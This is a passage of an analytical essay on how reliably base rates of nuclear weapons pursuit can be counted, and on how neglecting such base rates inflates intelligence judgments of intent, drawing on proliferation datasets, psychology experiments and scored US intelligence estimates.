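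The evidence is weaker than the statistics make it look. Kaplow's definition of the measure appears to include the state whose behaviour he is predicting, so a new violation would worsen the record that is supposed to explain it. In his models, states that have a defence pact with a nuclear power are also more likely to pursue weapons, the opposite of what most research finds. There are only nine violators, so a few unusual cases, such as South Korea and Taiwan, can produce such a result.

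His chart also seems to count Iraq as a violator until the 2000s, although American investigators concluded that it had ended its nuclear programme about a decade before the 2003 invasion. The treaty's best years were the 1990s, when 51 states joined and no new programme began. But the Cold War had ended by then, so fewer states may have wanted nuclear weapons, whatever other members were doing.

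## How far can the counts be trusted?

Only about twenty states have ever had a known nuclear weapons programme, so adding or removing two or three changes every rate given so far. Montgomery and Sagan complain in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) that the start and end dates of programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold for other plausible dates. They also warn against rushing to apply such findings to policy.

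### Disputed cases

Jo and Gartzke acknowledge that some of their dates are uncertain. They think North Korea probably launched a concerted effort between 1980 and 1982, and use 1982 because South Korean intelligence first reported construction at Yongbyon that year. Their entry for Yugoslavia gives 1948 as the start in its heading and 1953 in its text. The 1948 date matches an allegation about President Tito's intentions, and the 1953 date matches an official document that named atomic weapons as a goal.

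The gap is much wider for Iraq. Jo and Gartzke date its programme from 1973, when it began negotiating to buy French reactors, to 2002. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the secret weapons project to Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and thinks Saddam Hussein had basically given up on it by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Iraq counts once in the lifetime share either way, but Jo and Gartzke's dates give it 30 years of pursuit instead of about ten, which triples its weight in any estimate of how many states have a programme under way at a given time.

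Two lists can also give the same total but include different countries. For 2000, Singh and Way's revised dates and Jo and Gartzke's dates both show three states pursuing a weapon. Both include Iran and North Korea, but the third state is Libya for Singh and Way and Iraq for Jo and Gartzke. Jo and Gartzke's list omits Libya altogether, although Libya had admitted its programme almost three years before their codebook appeared.

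Only Singh and Way count Libya and Egypt as having had a programme, and only Jo and Gartzke count Sweden. Reclassifying one such country changes the share of the 31 ENR states that sought a weapon by about three percentage points, and the share of the 69 reactor states by about one and a half. The totals of 19 and 21 programmes make the lists look more alike than they are, because the disagreements partly cancel out. Counting only the 16 states on both lists gives a rate of 52 per cent for ENR states and 23 per cent for reactor states. Counting all 24 states on either list gives 77 and 35 per cent.

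Hymans says there is rough agreement on 17 dedicated projects, and that his main patterns persist under other codings. The most striking is that all seven projects launched before 1970 produced a bomb, compared with three of the ten launched since. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, seven of the 12 programmes begun before 1970 succeeded (58 per cent), compared with three of the nine later ones (33 per cent). The five early failures were Sweden, Yugoslavia, Taiwan, and wartime Germany and Japan. The early programmes still did better, but the p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.39, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance. Montgomery and Sagan found that this kind of check was missing.

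### A view from Washington

Americans compiled much of the data on nuclear programmes, relying heavily on English-language histories and American official sources. Colgan (2019), in *American Bias in Global Security Studies Data*, lists Singh and Way's dataset among three major datasets whose coding arguably favours the United States. By bias he means that people from other countries would, on average, code the same facts differently. He shows that recoding each dataset changes some of the statistical findings based on it. Braut-Hegghammer (2019), in *Proliferating Bias?*, asks whether a similar bias affects how American political scientists study nuclear weapons. Their work suggests that the datasets under-record weapons activity by countries friendly to the United States, which would make the overall rate too low.

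The list of ENR states with no recorded programme fits this suspicion. Five of the seven (Belgium, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway) were founding members of NATO. But American protection also gave these countries less reason to want a bomb, so fair coding would produce the same list. Both datasets include Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, despite their friendly relations with the United States. If coders had missed programmes in two of the five NATO countries, the broadest count would rise from 24 to 26 of the 31 ENR states, or 84 per cent.

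Coders can only record what somebody has written about, so it also matters which countries scholars study. The Watson Institute's *American Bias and Blind Spots on World Politics* (2019), which introduces the journal issue Colgan edited and in which both articles appeared, treats attention as a separate problem from accuracy. Hendrix's *Forget the 800-pound gorilla* (2019) describes a study of how often four leading journals had mentioned each country since 1970. He and his co-author found little sign that American allies in general got more attention than their size and their wars would explain. The exceptions were Israel, which received more than three times as many mentions as their model predicted, and Taiwan, which received 40 per cent more. Scholars are less likely to have overlooked a weapons programme in Israel or Taiwan than in, say, Norway. The study covered only English-language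 journals, so it can't show what researchers writing in other languages have noticed.

Bias can distort comparisons more than totals. Poor Toulabi found overcounting in the chemical weapons data, where unsupported American allegations inflated the number of poor countries listed. Suppose that ten friendly and ten hostile states each include five with real programmes, but coders miss two of the friendly ones and wrongly add two hostile ones. The overall rate is still correct at 50 per cent, but the rate appears to be 30 per cent for friendly states and 70 per cent for hostile ones. An analyst who uses 70 per cent as the starting estimate for a new adversary is starting far too high.

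### Programmes nobody has found

Some programmes may still be unknown, and finding them could only raise the recorded rates. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars on its nuclear project, and Hymans says that neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence services knew about it until they found it by chance at the end of the 1991 Gulf War. Yugoslavia's second programme ended in 1987, and Jo and Gartzke rely for it on research published 13 years later, in 2000.

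The table shows how two or five undiscovered programmes would change the figures, assuming they were in states already in the group but not yet counted as having sought a weapon. The last row assumes that since 1985 about ten states at a time have had an ENR plant but neither weapons nor a known programme. Over 40 years, that makes about 400 state-years in which no programme is known to have started.

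| Rate | As recorded | With two hidden programmes | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor states that sought a weapon (19 of 69) | 28% | 30% | 35% |
| ENR states that sought a weapon (19 of 31) | 61% | 68% | 77% |
| NPT members that sought one after joining (9 of 182) | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Annual chance that an ENR state starts a programme, since 1985 | 0% | 0.5% | 1.25% |

Five hidden programmes would raise the lifetime shares by at most 16 percentage points. The recent annual rate is far more sensitive to hidden programmes because it starts from zero. At 1.25 per cent a year, a state has about a 12 per cent chance of starting a programme within a decade, which is not negligible.

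A state that hid its programme might also have hidden its plant, and would then be missing from the list of capable states too. Adding five such states to both counts would raise the ENR rate only to 24 of 36, or 67 per cent. Fuhrmann and Tkach expect any missing plants to be in countries already under suspicion. Most of those countries are already on the lists of programmes, so a new discovery there would not change the lifetime share, though it could change the number of states pursuing a weapon today.

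Some recorded programmes may never have existed, which would make the recorded rate too high. A state can meet Jo and Gartzke's test for an undeclared programme by buying a power reactor or building a uranium mill, even if it only wants to generate electricity.

### States that keep the option open

Japan is on Jo and Gartzke's list because of its wartime programme. Its later behaviour is much harder to classify. It studied nuclear weapons in secret before ratifying the NPT, and it has built commercial plants that could make bomb material. A Japanese prime minister could sincerely prefer not to build a bomb while American protection lasts, but want to be able to build one quickly if it ends. Whether such a leader "wants nuclear weapons" depends on what the United States does, so the question has no yes-or-no answer. The next prime minister may have different preferences, and most will never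 have to decide whether to build a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Tkach suggest that Japan may have been hedging in this way, but they don't class its plants as military because no weapons programme was under way. Ariel Levite's looser list, which Jo and Gartzke summarise, adds five ENR states that have no programme in either main dataset: Algeria, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway. Singh and Way count 61 per cent of the ENR states as seekers. Adding every state that Jo and Gartzke or Levite would include raises this to 29 of 31, or 94 per cent, which is a larger effect than that of any other choice about what counts as seeking.

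Hedging is also hard to observe, because it works best when other countries don't see a weapons programme. Fuhrmann argued in August 2026 that a state can deter enemies with a bomb it hasn't built only if it can make fissile material, it reassures others that it isn't bent on arming, and the stakes are high enough to make a threat to arm believable. He thinks Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are especially well placed, partly because few if any foreign observers believe they have a bomb programme under way. A successful hedger therefore leaves much the same public record as a state that never wanted a weapon, and coders will tend to classify both the same way.

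A state may even build an ENR plant to attract offers in return for not using it. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, used event data, which are coded records of dealings between governments, to study how the United States treats countries with ENR plants. Countries with openly declared laboratory-scale plants received more cooperative overtures from Washington, while those that tried to keep such plants secret received fewer. The researchers argue that uncertainty about a plant's purpose gives the United States a reason to offer cooperation, and that these offers may help to prevent proliferation. If so, some states recorded as abstainers might have gone further without an American offer, and a rate based on their behaviour would be too low for states that get no such offer.

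Even the number of states that have had nuclear weapons depends on whether one counts those that never sought them. Mattiacci and colleagues count 13 where most scholars count ten, probably because they include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Levite lists these three as states that "attained but gave up" the bomb. They inherited warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, so they possessed nuclear weapons without ever running a programme to get them.

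The present-day count depends most on how hedgers are classified. Of the six countries without nuclear weapons discussed earlier (Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands), one is seeking a bomb if Iran is counted as doing so. The count rises to four if Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are all using their plants as a deterrent and this kind of deterrence counts as seeking. An analyst looking for a secret bomb project should leave hedgers out, but one who wants to know which states could arm soon after losing an ally's protection should include them and expect a much higher rate.

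### Ten out of 31

Fuhrmann and Tkach's figure of ten nuclear powers among 31 capable states comes to 32 per cent. Statisticians would usually attach a 95 per cent confidence interval to a share based on so few cases. The Wilson method, which works well for small samples, keeps every underlying rate p that satisfies

|10/31 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/31)

The square root is the typical distance between the true rate and the share observed in a sample of 31. In about 95 per cent of samples, the observed share falls within 1.96 times that distance of the true rate. Solving for p gives a range of about 19 to 50 per cent. The same calculation gives 44 to 76 per cent for the 19 ENR states that sought a weapon, and 3 to 9 per cent for the nine NPT violators.

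It isn't obvious what such a range means here. Pollsters need one because they question a thousand people to learn about millions, but Fuhrmann and Tkach tried to list every country that ever built a plant. The statement that ten of those 31 countries acquired weapons has no sampling error.

The interval makes sense if history could have gone differently. Hymans gives the example of China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, three years ahead of schedule, under a general who protected his scientists from political interference. Two years later Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading scientists to work on farms. Hymans thinks that under a merely competent manager, China would probably still have had no bomb a decade later. On this view each outcome was partly luck, and the interval gives the range of underlying success rates that could plausibly have produced ten successes.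 An analyst needs that underlying rate to make predictions about a future state.

But the formula assumes that the states' outcomes were independent, and they plainly weren't. Brazil expanded its nuclear work in response to Argentina's, and the two countries gave up their programmes together in 1990. If states moved in pairs like this, the 31 would count as only about 15 independent cases, and the interval would widen to roughly 15 to 57 per cent. Even that interval wouldn't account for coding errors, hidden programmes or any change in behaviour since the Cold War.

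The count of zero known starts among ENR states since 1985 also has an interval. If each state's true chance of a start were 0.75 per cent a year, the probability of seeing none in 400 state-years would be about 5 per cent. The count therefore rules out a high rate, but not one of half a per cent a year.

### What holds up

None of these problems removes the difference between states with an ENR plant and those with only a reactor. Under the strictest coding, 16 of the 31 plant owners had programmes, and neither dataset records any among the 38 states with only a reactor. Even if five of those 38 had undiscovered programmes, their rate would be 13 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for plant owners, and the two confidence intervals would not overlap.

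It is also safe to say that fewer than half of the states with a reactor have run a weapons programme. The 24 states on either list plus five hidden ones would be 42 per cent of the 69. Even including states that only explored a programme, Bleek counts 31, or 45 per cent, so at least four more would have to be discovered to get above half.

The slowdown since the 1980s looks just as solid. Singh and Way's revised dates show 17 starts in the 40 years to 1985. At that pace there would have been about ten more by 2009, when those data end, but there were none, or one if Syria counts. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a drop, and it would take about nine or ten secret programmes to make up the difference.

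The exact share of plant owners that sought a weapon is unreliable, because defensible ways of counting put it anywhere from 52 to 94 per cent. Rates for narrower groups are unreliable too. Six of the eight NPT members with both a plant and a hostile neighbour had weapons programmes, which is 75 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from 41 to 93 per cent, and that excludes any uncertainty about which neighbours were hostile.

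## How does ignoring the base rate inflate a judgment of intent?

An analyst who ignores the base rate still starts from some probability, often close to 50 per cent. Few capable states now have a weapons programme, so this is usually much too high, and evidence that should raise only moderate suspicion looks close to proof. Starting from even a rough base rate avoids most of this error.

### Bayes' rule with counts

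Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10 per cent becomes 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the state seeks a weapon than if it does not. The prior probability is the probability that the state seeks a weapon before considering the evidence, and a base rate is one way to set it.

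Suppose that 100 states could build some weapon and 10 of them are seeking it. An indicator, such as secret purchases of specialised equipment, appears in 80 per cent of the seekers and 16 per cent of the other states, which sometimes hide purchases for other reasons. Eight seekers and about 14 other states therefore show the indicator, so a state that shows it has about an 8 in 22, or 36 per cent, chance of being a seeker. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio of 80/16, or 5, turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 5 to 9.

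An analyst who starts from even odds ends up with odds of 5 to 1, or an 83 per cent probability, that the state is a seeker. The analyst has judged the indicator correctly, so the error comes entirely from starting as if 50 of the 100 states were seekers. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates. Its last column applies if the analyst looks for the indicator and doesn't find it.

| Seekers among 100 capable states | Chance that a state is a seeker if it shows the indicator | Chance if it does not |
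|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 36% | 3% |
| 25 | 63% | 7% |
| 50 | 83% | 19% |
| 75 | 94% | 42% |

If the true base rate is 10 per cent, an analyst who starts from even odds also overestimates the chance that a state showing no sign of secret purchases has a programme. The analyst would put that chance at 19 per cent, when it should be about 3 per cent.

Ignoring the base rate leads an analyst to underestimate intent when more than half of the group are seekers. With 75 seekers, the correct answer is 94 per cent, but an analyst who starts from even odds gets 83 per cent. This could happen with nuclear weapons if the question is whether a state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant has ever had a programme, because about 60 per cent of such states have. If the question is whether such a state has a programme now, the base rate is far lower, and ignoring it inflates the answer.

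A 36 per cent chance is still more than three times the base rate, and it could easily justify an inspection. But a government might bomb a plant at 83 per cent and hold back at 36 per cent.

### Why people leave the rate out

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave volunteers short descriptions of men, supposedly picked at random from a set of 100. They told one group that the set contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The volunteers estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

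By Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer should be 5.4 times as high in the second group, however informative his description is. Someone who puts the probability at 50 per cent for the first group should put it at about 84 per cent for the second. People's answers actually averaged 50 and 55 per cent across the descriptions.

When the volunteers had no description, they correctly answered 30 and 70 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote a description irrelevant to the man's profession, saying only that he was 30, married, able and well liked. Both groups then typically answered 50 per cent. The useless information led people to ignore a base rate they had used correctly without it. A thick file on a foreign government might have the same effect on an analyst, even if little in it bears on weapons.

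People also ignored the base rate when they distrusted the evidence. In another of the experiments, graduate students in psychology read a personality sketch of a student named Tom W. and ranked the subjects he might be studying. More than 95 per cent thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities and education, a field that other volunteers estimated had about three times as many students. Yet they expected predictions from this type of personality test to be right only 23 per cent of the time. An analyst can similarly label a report "low confidence" and still base a conclusion on it rather than on the base rate.

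Heuer brought this research to the CIA in articles he wrote for its analysts between 1978 and 1986, later collected in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In his example, a fighter plane fires on an American reconnaissance aircraft at twilight during the Vietnam War, and the American pilot identifies the fighter as Cambodian. Tests show that the pilot identifies such planes correctly 80 per cent of the time, but 85 per cent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones. Only 12 of the 29 planes reported as Cambodian would be Cambodian, so the chance that the pilot is right is 41 per cent.

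Heuer thinks people overlook the 85 per cent because the mix of planes in the area did not cause the attack. They reason much better if they hear instead that Vietnamese fighters carry out 85 per cent of the harassment in the area. Most then conclude that the odds are about even, close to the correct 41 per cent. If he is right, an analyst will more readily use a rate that comes with a reason, such as the rate for states with a hostile neighbour, than the rate for all plant owners. Heuer adds that people are even less likely to use a base rate if they have to research it themselves. Analysts have to do this for weapons programmes, by matching one list of countries against another.

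Percentages may be part of the difficulty. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) discusses a problem in which 1 per cent of women at a routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it. The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is therefore 7.8 per cent, but in an earlier study 95 out of 100 physicians put it at 70 to 80 per cent.

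The problem is easier with whole numbers. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and eight of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive, so eight of the 103 women with positive tests have cancer. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage presented problems in this form, people with no statistical training reasoned correctly up to half the time. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46 per cent of physicians did so too. Navarrete and Mandel (2016) write in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* that Kahneman and Tversky had already noticed that counts help.

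Counts help because they already include the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that a doctor who remembers every patient with a certain symptom, and how many of them had the disease, can ignore the base rate. An analyst could do the same with a complete record of suspected states. The earlier figure for biological weapons, that 23 of 44 suspected states had a programme or probably did, is such a record. But analysts probably remember the suspicions that proved right better than the ones that faded away, and they can't do the calculation without knowing how many faded away.

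### Tests on intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain promote Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks how consistent each item is with each explanation. The analyst favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. ACH has no step for asking how common each explanation is, so two explanations with equal evidence against them tie even if one is nine times as common. Although Heuer warns against ignoring base rates, an analyst who uses ACH to decide whether a state wants a weapon in effect starts from even odds.

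In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested this method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. A randomly chosen half learned ACH and used it. All the analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent) and how common each of 12 traits, such as the language spoken, was in each tribe.

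Only three of the 25 analysts using ACH (12 per cent) took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who worked without it (52 per cent). The correct probability that the man came from one of the two hostile tribes was 54 per cent. The published answers imply that an analyst who weighed every trait perfectly but treated the tribes as equally large would have arrived at nearly 70 per cent.

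Even so, the group that used base rates more often was no better at picking the right tribe. About a third of each group got it right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Some of the analysts who noticed the tribes' sizes presumably didn't know how to combine them with the other evidence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ACH leads analysts to leave out base rates, but it doesn't show that this makes their conclusions worse.

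Analysts can also make errors that look like base-rate neglect but have another cause. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 Canadian trainees problems in which the two possible groups were equally large, so ignoring the base rate would not change the answer. Many still gave incoherent answers. One likely reason is the inverse fallacy, confusing the probability of the evidence given the explanation with the probability of the explanation given the evidence. In the example with 100 states, an analyst who hears that 80 per cent of seekers make secret purchases would commit this fallacy by concluding that a state making secret purchases has an 80 per cent chance of being a seeker.

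That answer is so close to the 83 per cent from even odds that a supervisor could not tell which mistake the analyst had made. The two mistakes are easier to tell apart in the breast cancer problem. Someone who started from even odds would answer 89 per cent, but most physicians said 70 to 80 per cent, close to the test's 80 per cent detection rate. Mandel therefore thinks the inverse fallacy explains their answers better than base-rate neglect does.

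A short lesson in drawing the problem as a tree of counts helped with both mistakes. The share of trainees whose probabilities for the two possibilities consistently added up to 100 per cent rose from 54 per cent before the lesson to 83 per cent afterwards. Mandel tested them straight after the lesson, but earlier studies of similar training found that the benefit lasted at least five weeks.

People can also give evidence too little weight. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. With or without ACH, the participants revised their judgments less than the evidence warranted. An analyst who underreacts to the secret purchases can still overestimate intent by starting too high. For example, an analyst who starts at 50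 per cent and moves only to 70 is still at nearly twice the correct 36 per cent.

Teaching analysts to apply Bayes' rule one step at a time may not make their judgments more accurate. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, found that neither this method nor Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) improved accuracy. Combining several people's estimates and adjusting them to obey the laws of probability improved it considerably.

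### Capability is not evidence of intent

All 100 states in the example can build the weapon, whether or not they want it. Capability therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds that a state wants the weapon. It only places a state in the group of 100, which the 10 per cent base rate already reflects.

Ignoring the base rate is an easy mistake to make because almost every state that has sought a nuclear weapon has also had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, so a new plant looks like a first step toward a weapon. But the states that had a plant and never sought a weapon took the same step. The American officials who spoke in 1989 of 22 nations with chemical weapons similarly blurred the difference between being able to make such weapons and having them.

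Details of a plant can still be evidence of intent if they differ between states that seek a weapon and states that don't. Examples include building the plant in secret and enriching uranium far beyond what the country's reactors need. How much such a detail matters depends on how often states that don't want a weapon do the same thing.

It is also easy to use one fact twice, first to choose the reference class and then as evidence about the state. To see how, add another 100 states to the example, none of which can build the weapon, wants it or shows the indicator. The 10 seekers are now 5 per cent of 200 states. The indicator appears in about 14 of the 190 states that are not seekers, or 7.6 per cent of them, so the likelihood ratio rises from 5 to about 10.6. An analyst can now calculate the answer in three ways:

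| Starting group | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 states | 5% | 10.6, from all states | 36% |
| The 100 capable states | 10% | 5, from capable states | 36% |
| The 100 capable states | 10% | 10.6, from all states | 54% |

The last row is wrong because it counts the state's capability twice, though each step sounds reasonable. The analyst starts from 10 per cent because the state is capable, then notes that hardly any country in the world makes such purchases. But one reason so few do is that half of all countries couldn't use the equipment, and the analyst already accounted for this by starting from the capable states. For example, it is ordinary for a country that already enriches uranium to buy centrifuge parts, even though few countries worldwide do.

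An analyst can also count a hostile neighbour twice. Among NPT members with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, 35 per cent sought weapons. The share was 75 per cent among those that also had a hostile neighbour. If the analyst starts from 75 per cent, which already reflects the neighbour, and then triples the odds because of the neighbour, the result is 90 per cent. Tripling the odds from 35 per cent gives 62 per cent.

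Treating repeated reports of a single event as independent also inflates the result. If three agencies report the same secret purchase and the analyst makes this mistake, the probability in the original example rises from 36 to 93 per cent. In the experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. According to Karvetski and Mandel, they did so even more when the overlap was easier to see.

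Historical data can contain another kind of double counting. Jo and Gartzke date some undeclared programmes from a visible increase in nuclear activity, so a researcher who used their data to test how well such activity indicates a weapons programme would overestimate its reliability.

### How common is the mistake?

Psychologists disagree about how often people ignore base rates. Koehler (1996) reviewed the research in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* and concluded that people almost always use them, to an extent that depends on the task and on how people picture it. He added that base rates have more influence when people have learned them through experience. Thomsen and Borgida (1996) replied in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* that his critique was persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard.

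Both sides can cite the experiment with the engineers and lawyers. The gap between 50 and 55 per cent was statistically significant, so the volunteers did not ignore the base rate completely, but they gave it far less weight than Bayes' rule requires. Koehler (1997), in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, accepts that the interpretation of the research depends on whether one sets out to disprove that people ignore base rates or that they use them as Bayes' rule prescribes. Giving the base rate far too little weight makes an analyst's final estimate nearly as bad as ignoring it would.

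Koehler's criticism does mean that we can't assume intelligence analysts neglect base rates just because students did. In a task that stated the base rates clearly, about half of the British analysts who worked without ACH took them into account. Analysts could do better in real assessments, because they know their subject, or worse, because nobody gives them the base rate.

Koehler also argues that few real decisions fit the simple model in these experiments. The engineer problem, for example, depends on somebody picking the descriptions at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, treat this feature as crucial to whether people see a need for the base rate. States don't come to an analyst's attention at random. If an agency examines only states that have already aroused suspicion, the share of seekers among them should be higher than 10 per cent. The analyst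 can start from the higher rate among suspected states, or start from 10 per cent and count whatever aroused the suspicion as evidence, but doing both would count that evidence twice.

### Choosing the reference class

A harder objection is that no state has a single correct base rate, because the rate depends on the group it is compared with. For NPT members, the rate ranges from 5 per cent for all members to 75 per cent for those with both a plant and a hostile neighbour. An indicator with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise these rates to 21 and 94 per cent. An analyst who already suspects a state could pick the group that confirms the suspicion.

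An analyst can start with a broad group and treat the state's other traits as evidence, or start with a narrow group that already shares those traits. As the example with 200 states shows, both methods give the same result if every likelihood ratio is correct for its group. In practice, nobody has good likelihood ratios for most traits, and the narrow groups contain only a handful of states.

It therefore makes sense to start from the narrowest group that still has a reliable count, then adjust for the traits that group leaves out. Membership of the group shouldn't depend on whether a state seeks weapons, as it partly does for states with military enrichment plants. The analyst should choose the group before looking at the new evidence, so that a hunch about the state can't influence the choice.

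Dhami and colleagues list 50 per cent among the possible priors, but that figure depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities, so it is not a neutral starting point. If the two options are seeking a weapon or not, each gets 50 per cent. If the analyst instead gives equal shares to a nuclear programme, a chemical one, a biological one and none, the chance that the state is seeking a weapon rises to 75 per cent, although nothing about the state has changed.

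When several groups seem equally suitable, the analyst can give a range. *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), another reply to Koehler, distinguishes between being allowed and being required to set a probability equal to a base rate, and argues that a probability may be indeterminate. If reasonable base rates run from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of a programme given the secret purchases in the example is between 21 and 63 per cent. This range is wide, but it still excludes the 83 per cent reached by starting from even odds.

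### When the evidence should outweigh the rate

Strong evidence about a particular state can make the choice of base rate almost irrelevant. Suppose inspectors find something, such as a detailed warhead design, that would turn up in half of all seekers but only one in 1,000 other states. With that likelihood ratio of 500, a 10 per cent chance that the state is a seeker rises to 98 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance rises to 99.8 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky agree that evidence can overcome a low prior if it is accurate and distinguishes well between the possibilities. But they add that only someone who expects to be infallible may ignore the base rate entirely.

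An informant's story may contain details that only a real weapons programme would produce, but the informant may have made them up. Much of the evidence for invading Iraq in 2003 came from an informant with the code name Curveball, who falsely described working on a biological weapons programme. Suppose an equally convincing false story would emerge about one in 20 states that don't seek weapons. The likelihood ratio is then at most 20, however detailed the story is. If the base rate is 10 per cent, the story can raise the probability that a state is seeking weapons to no more than 69 per cent.

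More detail from the same informant won't raise that limit unless somebody can check it independently. If checks cut the chance of such a false story from one in 20 to one in 200, the limit rises to 96 per cent.

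## Have intelligence agencies in fact seen too many weapons programmes?

American intelligence agencies predicted far too many nuclear weapons programmes in the late 1950s. From 1960 their judgments of intent improved sharply, and they began to miss real programmes more often than they saw ones that didn't exist. Famous failures can't show which error is more common, and a single wrong forecast proves little. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 per cent and then loses, which could mean poor judgment or bad luck. The usual remedy is to score many judgments together.

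### Predictions of intent, 1957 to 1966

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored American judgments from National Intelligence Estimates about which countries wanted nuclear weapons. The CIA coordinated these estimates on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies. Analysts usually looked ten years ahead. In 1961, for example, their task was to estimate the nuclear capabilities and intentions of non-communist countries "over the next decade" (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61*).

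Miller's online appendix says he scored a judgment as correct if analysts gave an event odds above 50 per cent and it happened within the period, or gave it odds below 50 per cent and it didn't happen. He used Singh and Way's dates to determine whether and when each country pursued nuclear weapons. He scored 199 judgments and left out another 54, about a fifth of the total, because analysts had hedged them with words such as "could" or "might" that no outcome could contradict.

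Close to 80 per cent of the 199 assessments were correct, but the early ones were much less accurate than the later ones. The counts in the table come from his percentages. A false positive is a predicted programme that never happened, and a false negative is a real programme that analysts failed to predict.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable judgments | 43 | 156 |
| Analysts predicted that the country would seek weapons | 32 (74%) | 51 (33%) |
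| The country did seek weapons | 18 (42%) | 56 (36%) |
| Predictions of a weapons effort that were right | 14 of 32 (44%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Predictions of no weapons effort that were right | 7 of 11 (64%) | 92 of 105 (88%) |
| False positives | 18 | 8 |
| False negatives | 4 | 13 |

Analysts recognised countries that did seek weapons about equally well in both periods, 78 per cent of the time in 1957–58 and 77 per cent in the 1960s. But they raised far fewer false alarms in the 1960s, predicting a weapons effort in 8 of the 100 cases where none occurred, compared with 18 of 25 (72 per cent) in 1957–58. A prediction that a country would seek weapons therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in 1957–58, which made it almost worthless as evidence, and nearly 10 in the 1960s.

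*National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), the National Security Archive's collection of the declassified documents, shows that in 1957 analysts gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb and thought Sweden likely to have one. They were nearly certain that "an increasing number of countries will obtain possession of nuclear weapons" within ten years. By 1963 they predicted no widespread proliferation over the next decade.

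At least 14 of the 18 early false positives concerned seven countries: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. All seven are on Fuhrmann and Tkach's list of states with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, so the analysts were probably predicting from ability, which these countries shared with the states that did seek weapons. The analysts were not exaggerating the malice of enemies, as American officials later did with some chemical and biological allegations, since all but Sweden were American allies.

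Sweden shows how much the scoring depends on definitions. Its military ran a secret weapons research programme in the 1950s and 1960s, which Singh and Way count only as exploration. Analysts who predicted a Swedish bomb were right that Sweden was interested, although it never built one. The overall pattern held when Miller used Bleek's codings instead of Singh and Way's, with 49 per cent of the early judgments and 83 per cent of the later ones correct.

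### Worse than quoting the rate

Unlike the count of right and wrong answers, the Brier score reflects how confident the analysts were. It squares the gap between each judgment's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

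A forecaster who knows only the base rate r, and gives it as every forecast, scores r × (1 − r). Using the rates in the table, this is .243 for 1957–58 and .230 for 1960–66. Miller compares these benchmarks with the analysts' scores for the countries identified as intelligence targets in 1958. The analysts' early judgments on those countries scored .520, more than twice as bad as the benchmark, but their later ones scored .065, which is far better.

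The comparison is a little unfair to the early analysts, because the 42 per cent figure comes from outcomes that nobody knew in 1957. But they could have scored better by saying 50 per cent every time, or even by choosing probabilities at random, which scores about .33 on average. A score as bad as .520 requires confident forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Of 14 early judgments that Miller codes as completely certain, only six proved right.

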